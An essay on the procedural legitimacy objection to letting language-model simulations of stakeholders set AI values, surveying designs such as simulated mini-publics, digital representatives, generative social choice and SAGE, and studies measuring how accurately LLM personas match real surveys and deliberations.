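# The Procedural Legitimacy Objection to Simulated Stakeholder Input in Setting AI Values

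## The objection and what it claims

A company that releases an AI assistant has to decide how the assistant should behave where people disagree, such as which requests it refuses, how it handles religion or sex, and when it offers an opinion. This is value-setting, which means deciding the rules, principles or priorities that a developer trains or instructs an AI system to follow. The stakeholders are everyone the system's behaviour will affect, whether or not they use it.

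Asking stakeholders takes time and money. Language models can produce text that closely resembles survey answers, and developers and researchers have proposed letting such text shape the rules. Simulated stakeholder input means answers, votes or arguments that a language model produces in place of stakeholders. The practice extends beyond AI companies. The trade-press article *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (eWEEK, 2025) reports that public bodies use models to anticipate how "rural voters" might react to climate legislation. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of consultation in urban planning, notes that venture-funded firms now offer "synthetic audiences" to anyone with a proposal to test.

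The procedural legitimacy objection is that even a perfectly accurate simulation of stakeholders cannot provide the consent, voice and accountability that taking part provides. Voice means the chance to put one's case to the deciders in one's own terms and have it seriously considered. Accountability means that an identifiable decider has a duty to answer to the people affected, who can contest, correct or sanction the decision.

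### A rule that "the public" chose

Suppose a developer has to decide whether its assistant may volunteer its own view on contested moral questions. For example, a user might ask for help with a letter to a sister who is considering an abortion, and the assistant could add its own verdict on abortion unasked. The developer drafts a rule against volunteering such views. Staff then write 10,000 personas, each a prompt that tells a language model to answer as a person of a given age, region and occupation, and ask each one about the draft rule. 62% of the answers favor the rule, so the developer adopts it and announces that "the public" chose it.

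The case is invented. What matters about it is that nobody outside the company did anything. No one read the draft, complained about its wording or had second thoughts, and the sample could as easily have held a million people, since its size is a number in a script. A sceptic might well doubt the 62%. The procedural legitimacy objection leaves the figure alone and concerns the word "chose". As an argument it runs:

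1. A developer who imposes values on other people needs procedural legitimacy: a right to decide that comes from the way of deciding, as distinct from how good the decision is.
2. Procedural legitimacy depends on what the affected people do and on how the decider stands towards them. They consent, they speak, they hold the decider to account.
3. A simulation predicts such acts without anyone performing them.
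4. So accuracy, however great, cannot supply procedural legitimacy.

The conclusion is only that the 10,000 answers gave the developer no additional right to adopt the rule. The rule may still be a good one, and the developer might have a right to adopt it from some other source, such as ownership of the product or a statute.

Defenders of simulation have several ways of resisting, and they attack different steps.

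- Against premise 1, they can say that good results are what give a decider the right to decide, or that a company writing rules for its own product imposes nothing on anybody.
- Against premise 2, they can say that hypothetical consent is enough, meaning agreement that people would give under stated conditions but have not given. If so, an accurate prediction of agreement is very nearly the thing required.
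- Against premise 3, they can point to AI delegates, agents that real people set up to take part on their behalf and can inspect and correct. There somebody has acted. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, describe projects that train models to predict one person's political judgments so that the model can stand in for that person in a collective decision.
- Some defenders can accept the whole argument and ask what would have happened otherwise. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a legal paper, makes the comparison with agencies that consult nobody, or that open a consultation and receive millions of comments, many of them fake.

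### Why the choice of values counts as political

Premise 1 treats the developer a little like a government, and that needs defending. The defense usually starts with *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) by Gabriel, then a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind. Gabriel separates the technical question of how to build values into a machine from the question of which values to build in, and argues that finding the true moral theory would not answer the second question. People hold a variety of reasonable beliefs about how to live, and someone who had discovered the truth about morality still couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument alone. Designing AI around that truth would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it, and Gabriel thinks this could end in domination if the technology is powerful. Gabriel therefore calls the problem "political not metaphysical"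 and asks whether people who disagree have a fair way of deciding which principles AI should follow.

Gabriel then considers several fair ways of deciding. One is to look for principles that people with different moral outlooks already accept for their own reasons, with human rights as the main candidate. Another is to ask what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's thought experiment in which the parties know neither their place in society nor their own moral beliefs. Others are to add up individual views or to put the matter to discussion and a vote. The objection relies most on Gabriel's remark that a democratic process can show that people have actively endorsed a principle, and that this endorsement makes the principle binding in a way that justification alone would not. But the paper also gives the other side some support, because choice behind the veil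 is hypothetical and doesn't require anyone to take part.

Gabriel also hedges the point about legitimacy, saying that it may not be a concern for weaker forms of AI and that technologies that make decisions at a national or international scale "may need" endorsement of this kind. The hedge is sensible, because political philosophers developed most of the relevant theory for states. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, defines a state's legitimacy as the exclusive right to impose binding duties on its subjects, together with the right to be obeyed and to use force to secure obedience. An AI developer claims none of these rights. Its rule binds the assistant, and a user who dislikes the rule can often use a different assistant.

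The analogy still holds for power over the conditions in which other people speak and find things out. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that social media and search companies already hold this power and that the public judges them by public standards. Some of them responded by copying public institutions. They wrote quasi-legal rules and set up appeals, and Meta created an Oversight Board that issues reasoned opinions. Abiri thinks such procedures can legitimate how a company moderates speech but leave open why it should hold that power at all. For the running case, this suggests that premise 1 is stronger when the assistant reaches more people and the subject is more contested. A start-up with a few thousand users could probably ignore the premise. A developer whose assistant half a country consults about abortion could not ignore it as easily, though its position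 is still not that of a state.

### A right to decide, a good rule and a satisfied public

"Legitimacy" has several meanings, and much of the dispute over simulation comes from switching between them. Simmons mainly distinguishes justifying an institution from showing that it is legitimate. Justifying a kind of state means showing that having such states is morally acceptable and better than having none. On the view Simmons takes from John Locke, whether a particular state is legitimate depends on the actual history of its relations with its subjects. One of the examples is a minimal state that protects everyone in its territory and redistributes nothing, but was imposed by force on people who mostly or entirely did not consent. It could be just the sort of state a philosopher would justify and still have no special right to rule.

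The rule in the running case might be excellent in the same way. Perhaps an assistant that volunteers moral verdicts makes people lazier or angrier, and the rule prevents this. That would justify the rule without showing that the public had authorised it.

Philosophers disagree about how much procedure matters to legitimacy. *Political Legitimacy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010, substantively revised 2023) describes the range of views. Instrumentalists hold that only the quality of the results counts, so a regime that gets better results without democracy is no less legitimate for lacking it. Pure proceduralists hold that only the procedure counts, and many philosophers combine the two views. The objection needs procedure to count for something, which the mixed views grant, so its main opponents on premise 1 are instrumentalists.

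Premise 2 needs more than that, though. Flipping a coin is a fair procedure, as David Estlund points out in a challenge reported in the encyclopedia entry, and it involves consulting nobody. A simulation that gave every group its proportionate weight would seem at least as fair. If procedural legitimacy were only fairness, the developer could claim to have it. The objector therefore has to say what taking part adds to fairness, and the same entry lists some candidates. Thomas Christiano argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff say that democracy avoids subordinating some people to the decisions of others. Cristina Lafont objects to treating citizens as sources of information for finding the correct answer, when the decider owes them a justification. She is criticizing theories of democracy, but it is hard to think of a clearer case of what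 she objects to than a method that gets the information without involving the citizens. The argument depends mostly on these answers, and someone who finds none of them convincing should probably reject premise 2.

Perceived legitimacy is whether people in fact accept a decision or a decider as rightful. Social scientists, following Max Weber, measure it with surveys and experiments, and Abiri uses the word mainly in this sense. It matters in practice because cooperation and compliance depend on it. But Simmons gives a strong reason to distinguish it from a right to decide. If subjects' attitudes made a state legitimate, a state could increase its legitimacy by indoctrinating them. Similarly, on a small scale, users who read and believed a false statement that the public chose the rule might accept the rule more readily, which would increase the developer's perceived legitimacy.

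People's sense of legitimacy also depends on whether they win. In interviews for *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study that compared several ways of taking part in a group decision, one participant said "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". Participants who could neither express themselves nor see how the votes were split described the process as hollow. The second finding fits the objection, but both findings are reports of how a process felt. Survey results of this kind could not refute premise 2, even if everybody felt content with simulated consultation, and widespread discontent would not prove it.

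### Accuracy is a separate complaint

The most common worry about simulated people is that they are poor likenesses. A model may produce what eWEEK's article calls "a fluent stereotype" instead of a group's real spread of opinion. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* introduces a benchmark for it. According to eWEEK, the test gives a model a real group's demographic information and samples of the group's past answers, has it predict how the group's opinions will divide on a new question, and compares the prediction with the actual division. The article adds that the framework is not meant to settle whether anyone should use such predictions to make policy.

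Critics often don't separate the two complaints. The ethics statement of *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) says in one sentence that "Simulated participants are not people" and that the study's results count against letting them stand in for a public in policy decisions. Better results could overturn only the second claim, although the first is presumably there to explain why the simulated participants needed no protection as research subjects. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) likewise asks modellers to treat any divergence between a model's output and a community's own reports as a failure of the model, and asks policymakers to give the community a formal chance to contest the results. A good enough model would meet the first demand, which is for accuracy, but the second would remain because its point is that the community gets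 to act.

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) comes closer to a pure statement of the objection. In its example, a clinic tries out treatments on a digital twin of a patient, Diego, before acting on him. A digital twin is a model conditioned on one real person's data to predict what that person would say or do. The paper grants that this may spare Diego harm. It objects that he becomes an object of prediction when he should have had a role in interpreting his own situation, and says that the ethical problem is "not simulation as such". Improving the twin would not give him that role.

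Suppose the developer in the running case later commissions a survey of 10,000 real people, and 62% of them also approve. This would resolve the complaint about accuracy, but the announcement would still be false, because those people answered after the developer had already decided. The announcement would be doubtful even if the survey had come first. A respondent who tells a pollster that a rule sounds reasonable has reported an opinion, and may not know that anyone intends to treat it as a vote. The objection can therefore apply to real people as well as simulated ones, since real people can also be used merely as sources of data, although they, unlike personas, are capable of doing more than supplying it.

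### Evidence and authority

This test relies on a distinction between two uses of input. In evidential use, the decider treats the input as information about what people think or would accept. In authorising use, the decider treats it as the source of the right to impose the rule. The objection applies only to authorising use.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a closely related distinction about the human judgments already used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they favour. Coyne asks why their judgments should count and finds three answers. On the extension model, annotators apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers may overrule them at will. Coyne's example is OpenAI's InstructGPT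 project, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. On the evidence model, annotators give the designers reasons to believe something, for instance that an output is harmful or that the community finds it offensive. On the authority model, because of who the annotators are, their judgments give the designers reasons to act, whatever the merits of those judgments.

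In Coyne's view, a lone annotator has no such authority, but a group might acquire it if it is a random or representative selection from the population and the designers agree to be bound by its judgments. The 10,000 personas don't meet the first condition. Their ages and regions may match the census perfectly, but none of them belongs to the population, so together they only describe a sample. The developer could meet the second condition by promising in advance to obey the result, though this would bind it in roughly the same way as agreeing to abide by a coin toss.

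Coyne complicates this in a passage on systems where a language model judges in place of annotators. Coyne allows that the model supplies evidence or, in some sense, authority, depending on what it draws on from its training data. If authority depends on who the judges are, it is hard to see how a model could supply it this way. The paper does not develop the idea, though a defender of simulation might want to.

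Coyne also says which role suits which question. The designers' own preferences are enough to decide an assistant's tone, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like, because the product is theirs and nobody else has much standing. For politically controversial subjects, where reasonable people go on disagreeing and no agreed standard settles things, Coyne recommends the authority model and thinks developers should seek binding input from the community. Whether an assistant should volunteer moral verdicts looks much more like the controversial subjects than like tone. If Coyne is right, the developer in the running case needed more than evidence about opinion.

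Coyne's paper calls what the developer did instead misattribution, which occurs when the public description of a process does not match its design. Staff wrote the rule, the personas and the question, picked the model, and decided that 62% was sufficient, so in substance the company extended its own judgment, but the announcement described an exercise of public authority. Coyne worries that responsibility for any harm then appears to pass to somebody else when the designers in fact retain most of it. This is close to what Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham have called "agency laundering".

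The developer could have announced that it chose the rule itself, and that one of its reasons was an estimate that most people would accept it. That would be evidential use, to which the procedural legitimacy objection does not apply. The estimate would still need to have some value as evidence, and the developer's only finding was a percentage. *Beyond the Townhall* cautions, based on its work on planning consultations, that a simulated audience can suggest which questions a public might raise but cannot show how many people actually needed to raise them.

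## Describing how simulated people enter the process

A company with better legal advice would probably say something vaguer than that "the public" chose its rule, and the misdescription would be harder to spot. The simplest remedy is to record who did what at each stage before asking what the process can justify.

### Who acts at each stage

Simulated stakeholder input can pass through as many as eight stages. For the developer with the 10,000 personas, the record looks like this:

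1. Staff chose the question, which was whether the assistant may volunteer moral views.
2. Staff selected the population by deciding which ages, regions and occupations to include, and in what proportions.
3. Staff built the personas by writing the prompts.
4. A language model generated the answers.
5. No simulated discussion took place, since each persona answered alone.
6. A script counted the answers, and staff decided that 62% was enough.
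7. Staff drafted the rule, in this case before they put any question to the model.
8. Engineers trained the assistant to follow the rule.

No stakeholder acts anywhere on the list, except in the thin sense that some of the staff presumably use the assistant themselves.

Other processes involve real people at various points, but it is easy to misjudge how much they do so when building the simulated people. *HAG* (2026) generates personas to suit a given topic from statistical patterns in public, anonymized survey data, so no persona reproduces an identifiable person. This protects privacy, as its ethics statement notes, but it also means that nobody can recognize herself in a persona and complain that it gets her wrong. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) likewise uses no interviews or individual records, yet reports errors on opinion surveys about as small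 as those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A builder can therefore get a fairly accurate simulation without contacting anyone.

A digital twin requires more from the person it simulates, who has to give an interview, fill in a questionnaire or at least leave some writing. These are human acts, but someone who gave an interview to a research project may, like a poll respondent, not know that a company will later use her answers to set a rule about abortion. The record should therefore include what the people thought they were doing.

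A stakeholder who takes part in one stage also hasn't necessarily taken part in the others. If the developer had polled real people about its draft, some might have preferred a different question, such as whether the assistant should discuss abortion with children at all, but they couldn't have raised it in a yes-or-no poll.

### Imitating a mini-public

*A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023) set out an early and unusually complete design. Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, published it in March 2023 as an idea for discussion, not a company plan. He starts from the premise that users want an AI system that fits their own preferences, but somebody also has to decide what people may use AI for and how it behaves by default. Companies mostly made those decisions alone. At OpenAI, for example, staff wrote a content policy and trained the models on it.

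The proposal imitates the mini-public, a group of citizens, usually drawn by lot, who study and discuss an issue and then make recommendations. A reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, whereas training a chatbot raises millions of small questions about values. Leike argues that citizens could write a constitution for an AI system but couldn't judge every data point that engineers label under it. He wants people to keep making the important decisions, through real mini-publics or other democratic institutions, and simulation to provide a cheap approximation for the rest. He estimates that a dollar's worth of computing in 2023 could simulate a deliberation lasting tens of hours.

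To build the system, the developer would first pay people to search chatbot conversations for sensitive topics, borderline cases in the content policy and contestable defaults. It would then hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on the resulting questions, and record what they said and decided. AI assistants would gather facts for the deliberators and help them understand one another. Each deliberator might also write a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views. Leike prefers these statements to demographic labels because people in the same demographic group often disagree.

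The next step is to fine-tune a language model, or train it further, on the recordings so that it learns how a person with a given background takes part in such a discussion. When a new value question arises, copies of the model, each assigned a different background, deliberate about it, and an aggregation rule combines their conclusions into an answer.

Leike leaves the aggregation rule open and warns that much depends on it. The copies could argue until they reach a compromise, or take an ordinary vote, which tends to neglect a minority's strongly held views. They could also use quadratic voting, in which each additional vote on an issue costs more than the one before, but voters can still cast more votes on the issues they care about most. Among real people this invites a black market in votes, but a designer can prevent simulated voters from trading.

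Leike considers several ways to check the model. The original deliberators could score how well it expresses their values, and the developer could compare its decisions with those of real mini-publics. He thinks this comparison comes closest to what matters. It is also the most expensive check, because somebody has to convene the mini-publics.

The most concrete application is a button for contesting a ChatGPT response. Pressing it starts a simulated mini-public that discusses whether the response was appropriate. The user can read the whole discussion and join in. If the simulated group disagrees with the response, the case can go to human reviewers and from there into training.

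Real people take part at several points. Hired deliberators speak for themselves, some users object to particular responses, and reviewers look at disputed cases. On most questions, though, only the simulated group deliberates, and nearly everyone the answer will affect is absent.

Leike says a major drawback for legitimacy is that people don't actually take part and that the process relies on technology most of them won't understand. The hired deliberators have far more influence on the results than anybody else. Part of the appeal of a real mini-public is that anyone might be selected for it, and he concedes that a simulated one lacks this. He also says that when a decision goes wrong there is no person to blame, because no person made it. That seems too strong, since somebody chose the deliberators, the aggregation rule and the training data, but it fairly describes how the process would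 look to a user with a grievance.

Some of the advantages Leike lists are hard to reconcile with the idea that the simulation represents the public. For instance, designers could make the simulated participants more willing to compromise than real people, though Leike admits this makes them less faithful. The more designers do this, the less well the result predicts what the public would decide. Leike also argues that the process is more inclusive because it can include members of groups that don't exist. His example is an Asian transgender man born in Sweden in the 1950s who loves Greg Egan's novels, but if no such man exists, this participant doesn't represent any member of the public.

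### Representation as an equal payoff

Leike prefers to check whether a simulated group decides as the real one would, and this check can also define what it means to represent someone. Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025) develop such a definition in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* and test it on data from real discussions.

They treat a collective decision as a group interacting with a mechanism. A participant's behavior is the probability of each thing they might say in each situation. The mechanism, τ, turns what people say into a new situation and eventually into an outcome, ω, such as a joint statement. Each participant gets some payoff from the outcome. π\* stands for the behaviors of the real group, and π̃ for the behaviors of the same group after a language model replaces one or more members. The problem is to say when the model is a good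 representative.

It could be a perfect clone, with the same probability as the person of saying each thing in each situation. Jarrett and colleagues think this asks too much, since a representative needn't copy someone's style if the mechanism responds only to content. They also think that matching utterances one by one tests too little, because small mismatches can compound as the interaction goes on. So they compare where the whole process leads:

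gap(π\*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] under π\*, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ )

Here Q assigns payoffs to outcomes, E[Q(ω)] is the list of payoffs that the participants can expect on average, and L measures the difference between the two lists. The maximum picks out the worst case among the mechanisms and payoff functions under consideration. A perfect representative has a gap of zero. (The paper calls the quantity "representativity", a little confusingly, since a high value means a poor representative.)

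A gap of zero guarantees that each participant's average payoff stays the same, but the group may still reach a different decision. If all the participants would be equally content with either of two final statements, a representative could tip the group from one to the other without changing any payoff. A zero gap would guarantee the same distribution of outcomes only if it held for every possible payoff function, not just the participants' actual ones.

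The data came from groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom, 2,290 participants in all. In each of 1,662 episodes, the participants wrote opinions on a question such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model trained as a mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants wrote critiques of it, and the mediator revised the draft. Participants didn't see one another's opinions or critiques. Researchers wrote 175 questions by hand, used a model to generate 10,000 more, and removed the unsuitable ones.

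Jarrett and colleagues simulated only the critiques. They fine-tuned models on most of the episodes, then gave them the real opinions of participants outside the training data and had them write critiques on those participants' behalf. One participant had accepted a mandatory wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model's critique for that person agreed with the draft and warned against a tax severe enough to make people leave.

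When fine-tuned models wrote critiques in place of one participant or all of them, the estimated payoffs fell little or not at all. Models without the fine-tuning did significantly worse. But these estimates came from another model, which predicts how far a participant would agree with a statement. Jarrett and colleagues say the participants' own endorsement would be the most solid test and leave it to future work.

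The mediator in the paper tended to disregard outlying critiques, which is more troubling for the definition than the use of estimates. If the mediator would have ignored a participant's critique anyway, a careful imitation of her, a bland "I agree" and silence all lead to the same payoffs, so under the definition they represent her equally well. Testing the representative against a wider range of mechanisms would separate the three, but a real decision usually has only one mechanism, and the people it tends to ignore are the ones who most need a representative.

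The procedural legitimacy objection disputes that representation can be defined by its outcome. Jarrett and colleagues first describe representation as the activity of making an absent person's preferences present through a proxy, but their formula measures only the results of that activity. If a clerk filled in Maria's ballot exactly as she would have and posted it without telling her, the count and every payoff would be the same, so the gap would be zero, but Maria wouldn't have voted. The formula gives the same result whether she appointed the clerk, had never heard of him or tried to stop him.

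An instrumentalist about legitimacy might reply that nothing important is missing. That position can be defended, but the formula doesn't support it. A defender of simulation who says that stakeholders took part because their representatives had a gap of zero is assuming what the objection denies. Jarrett and colleagues don't say this. They want a way to try out decision mechanisms with few resources before real people use them, and they state that they aren't advocating substitutes for human accountability.

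### Extending what real participants said

A design can also start with real people's answers to the question and use a model to extend them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that voters can choose only among options somebody has listed beforehand. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, voters couldn't pick a compromise between the status quo and a clean break. Fish and colleagues ask participants to write freely about an issue, then condense the answers into a small slate of statements, which should reflect the participants' views in proportion to how common they are.

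In this process, a language model predicts how highly a participant would rate a statement she hasn't seen, and it writes new statements that suit a group of a given size. The predicted ratings are the main simulated part, because they replace answers that the participants could have given if asked.

The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. With 100 participants and a slate of five statements, each statement has to represent 20 people. The slate fails if a group of 20 or more people would all rate some statement at or above a certain level, but each rate the statement assigned to them below that level. That first statement can be any possible statement on the topic, including one that nobody has written down.

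A simple algorithm meets this condition. It finds the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, adds it to the slate, assigns it to the 20 people who like it best, and sets them aside. Then it repeats this with the remaining 80 people, and so on. To see why this works, suppose that 20 people would all rate some other statement at 5 or more on a scale from 0 to 6, but each got a statement they rate below 5. Consider the round in which the algorithm first assigned a statement to one of them. All 20 were still unassigned when that round began, so the algorithm could have picked the statement they all rate at 5 or more. The statement it did pick must therefore have had a 20th-highest rating of at least 5, and everyone who got it rated it 5 or more. That includes the member of the group, who was supposed to have rated it below 5, so no such group can exist.

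The proof assumes that the model predicts every rating correctly and always finds the best statement, which no model does. The ratings predicted by OpenAI's GPT-4o were off by 0.93 points on average, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the slates that the method produces in practice. Fish and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the proof and the testing of the model as separate parts of the work. They also prove that, for large populations, the model can write statements from the answers of a random sample whose size doesn't grow with the population, provided that people's preferences have limited complexity.

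In a pilot study, 100 US residents described their views on abortion, and the method produced five statements. Fish and colleagues then recruited another 100 residents, matched an equal number to each statement, and asked each person how well the assigned statement captured their view. Eighty-four answered "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well".

Real people do much more here than in the designs that simulate a whole discussion or a person's critique. They explain their views on the actual issue in their own words, and real people also judge the resulting slate. But the 84 judges were not the people whose answers produced the slate, and they reported feeling well represented. That is evidence that the slate describes opinion well, which is all Fish and colleagues used it for.

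The paper's term "democratic process" could mislead a reader who expects more from it, because it formally means an algorithm that returns a slate of statements. If the developer in the running case ran this process, 100 people would explain what they think of an assistant that volunteers moral views, and the developer would receive five statements. The developer would still have to turn those statements into one rule, and the algorithm gives it no more right to do so than it had before.

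### Consulting a simulated population for each answer

Simulated people can also enter the process after the assistant is in use. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, proposes simulation-augmented generation, or SAGE, for questions about what people ought to do or think. When a user asks such a question, the assistant selects a reference population, which the user may be able to change. It queries simulations of individuals from that population, combines their judgments into a response, and reports whom it consulted and how representative the result is. SAGE is meant to address the concern that models steer users towards particular conclusions, by showing users what various people think and so helping them reach their own.

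*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) credits the original proposal to Milli and colleagues. In its example, a user asks whether national military service should be mandatory. The assistant might pick the user's country as the population, and the simulated citizens might mention defense preparedness and the opportunity cost of service.

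Simulating a whole country for every question would be far too slow, so Kraiczy and colleagues work out how few simulations will do. A builder simulates a random sample of n people, and for each question a routing step picks k of them, perhaps ten, to answer. The selection has to be proportional. Roughly, if three tenths of the population would value a particular answer, at least three of the ten answers should be about as good in the eyes of somebody in that group. For a population of size N, a sufficient sample is

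n = (1 / 2ε²) × log(2kN / δ)

where ε is the amount by which a group may have to exceed its proportional size before the guarantee protects it, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Because N appears only inside the logarithm, the sample can stay small. For the world's eight billion people, with k = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the formula gives about 16,000. The paper prints roughly 9,000, which corresponds to ε = 0.04, but the point stands either way.

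This guarantee also depends on how faithful the simulations are. The proof treats people's preferences and the simulated answers as directions in a mathematical space. If a simulation's answer can differ from its person's preferences by an angle of up to α, the guarantee loosens by 2α. It loosens by a further 4η if the router must choose simulations by predicting their answers, with an error of up to η.

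Kraiczy and colleagues could measure η but not α, because they had no access to the real people's preferences. In their experiments, they set α to zero and tested whether the selected simulations represented the rest. The selected simulations did this better than the alternatives tested, such as simulations picked at random, but this measures only how well a few simulated people represent many simulated people.

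The simulations drew on data from real people. One dataset came from 310 US participants who wrote about the 2024 campus protests on Remesh, an online discussion platform, and voted on one another's statements. Each simulation's prompt contained a participant's demographic profile, statements and votes. Since the data covered only four questions, Kraiczy and colleagues generated 1,000 new ones. One asked whether pension fund managers may consider ethical or political factors at some cost to returns, and the simulations answered it on behalf of people who had come to discuss campus protests. The other dataset came from 4,567 Reddit users who had judged strangers' personal conflicts, and the simulations relied on summaries of their Reddit histories.

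Compared with the other designs, SAGE gives one stakeholder, the user, a good deal of control. She chooses the question, may be able to adjust the population, and judges the answer herself. The people whose views the simulations imitate take no part at that point and presumably never learn of it.

The objection still applies to SAGE, even though the assistant reports opinions and imposes no verdict, because somebody has to decide that the assistant will handle moral questions this way and pick the default population. For the user writing to a sister who is considering an abortion, the default might be her country, her region or women of her sister's age, and the response could differ a lot depending on which is used. Somebody also has to decide how the assistant combines the answers, a step that Kraiczy and colleagues leave to future work. These decisions set values, and in a commercial product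 the developer would normally make them.

The table compares the designs by what real people contribute, what a model supplies in their place, and what the designers claim about the result.

| Design | Real human input | What is simulated | What its authors claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mini-public (Leike) | Recorded deliberations and written backgrounds of hired participants; challenges from users; human review of disputed cases | Discussion and decision on new value questions | A cheap approximation for the many small questions, with people still making the important decisions |
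| Digital representatives (Jarrett and colleagues) | Opinions of all participants; critiques from earlier discussions as training data | A participant's critique of a draft statement | Models can stand in with little or no loss of estimated payoff, which helps in testing decision mechanisms; no substitute for human accountability |
| Generative social choice (Fish and colleagues) | Free-text answers and ratings from participants; ratings of the final slate by a second sample | Participants' ratings of statements they have not seen | A proportionally representative slate, provably so if the model's predictions and statements are perfect |
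| SAGE (*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*; Kraiczy and colleagues) | The user's question and possible change of population; in the experiments, earlier statements, votes and posts by real people | Individuals' answers to the user's question | Users form their own judgments and can see whose views the response reflects |

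## Checking accuracy, and then granting it

These designs depend on simulated answers matching what real people would say, and other researchers have measured how closely they match. The match ranges from poor to fairly good, depending a lot on what information the model has about the people it imitates and on how familiar the question is.

### Personas against national surveys

The personas in the running case have only an age, a region and an occupation. The closest test of that method is *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, by a team mostly from KAIST, a South Korean university. The team had six language models answer eight policy questions in character as 640 ready-made personas of South Koreans. The personas were balanced by sex, age, education and region, and each had a short life story. The questions came from two national surveys of about 3,000 people each, so the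 team could compare the models' answers with those of real respondents.

With the main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the share of personas taking a given position differed from the share of real respondents by 31 percentage points on average. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points. For instance, nearly every persona preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, whereas real respondents split 61 to 39. Personas within a group were also too alike. When the team used original survey questions with longer lists of options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% or 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents matched in the same ways.

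Wrong percentages would matter less if the simulation correctly showed which groups favor a policy more than others. The team made 110 comparisons between groups, such as men and women or younger and older people. The main model's personas got the direction right in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10. Among the 39 comparisons where the real groups differed by more than five points, the personas reversed the direction 19 times and matched it 14 times. None of the six models got more than 51 of the 110 right, so a developer who wanted to know whether older people dislike a rule more than younger ones would do about as well by guessing.

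The life stories didn't help more than bare demographic labels did. The average gap was 41 points with no persona, 30 with the labels and 31 with the full story. Using the original questionnaire didn't help either, nor did switching to English and comparing 256 American personas with Pew Research Center surveys. When offered two positions on abortion, 97% of the American personas chose the first, compared with 61% of Pew's respondents.

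None of these personas carried a real person's opinions, and the team ran the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so other set-ups might do better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* reports a system that gets the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. On questions the system hadn't seen, from surveys it had seen, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real ones, compared with 5.6% if every group is assumed to answer like the country as a whole. Most of the accuracy was therefore available from the national figure alone, which comes from surveying people.

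### A simulated deliberation and a real one

A simulated mini-public has to reproduce the discussion accurately as well as the opinions. The KAIST team had groups of six agents, three on each side of a question, debate for three rounds and answer the survey again in private after each round. Across the six models tested, 41% to 50% of the agents had changed sides by the end. Two other models graded the transcripts, and their scores for how much the agents responded to one another rose as the debate went on.

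The team ran the same groups again, but let each agent see only its own earlier turns. In five of the six models, the groups ended in nearly the same place. In another test, with the main model, adding one line in the first round that restated an agent's starting position cut the share of switches from about half to almost none. So most of the movement didn't depend on anything another agent had said. The other agents' turns had a small effect, mainly on the one question where the personas weren't already lopsided.

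In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) based 1,200 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey and gave each one its respondent's position on two scales of cultural values. Pairs of personas then discussed subjects such as the retirement age. More than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values from the outset, whereas only 2% to 7% drifted away from them in later conversations.

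The KAIST team also compared its simulation with a real deliberation, South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In a deliberative poll, a panel of citizens answers a survey, studies and discusses the issue, and then answers again. The team created 498 agents from the records of real people who had answered the first survey, choosing records so that the agents matched the panel in initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent's prompt included the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favor of resuming construction, among those who took a side.

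| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The citizens' panel advised the government to resume construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. Every model gave the panel's real result correctly when the team asked directly, so a lack of information about the outcome doesn't explain the difference. The team also gave the reactors a fictional name to make that information less relevant, but this didn't bring any model more than two points closer to the panel.

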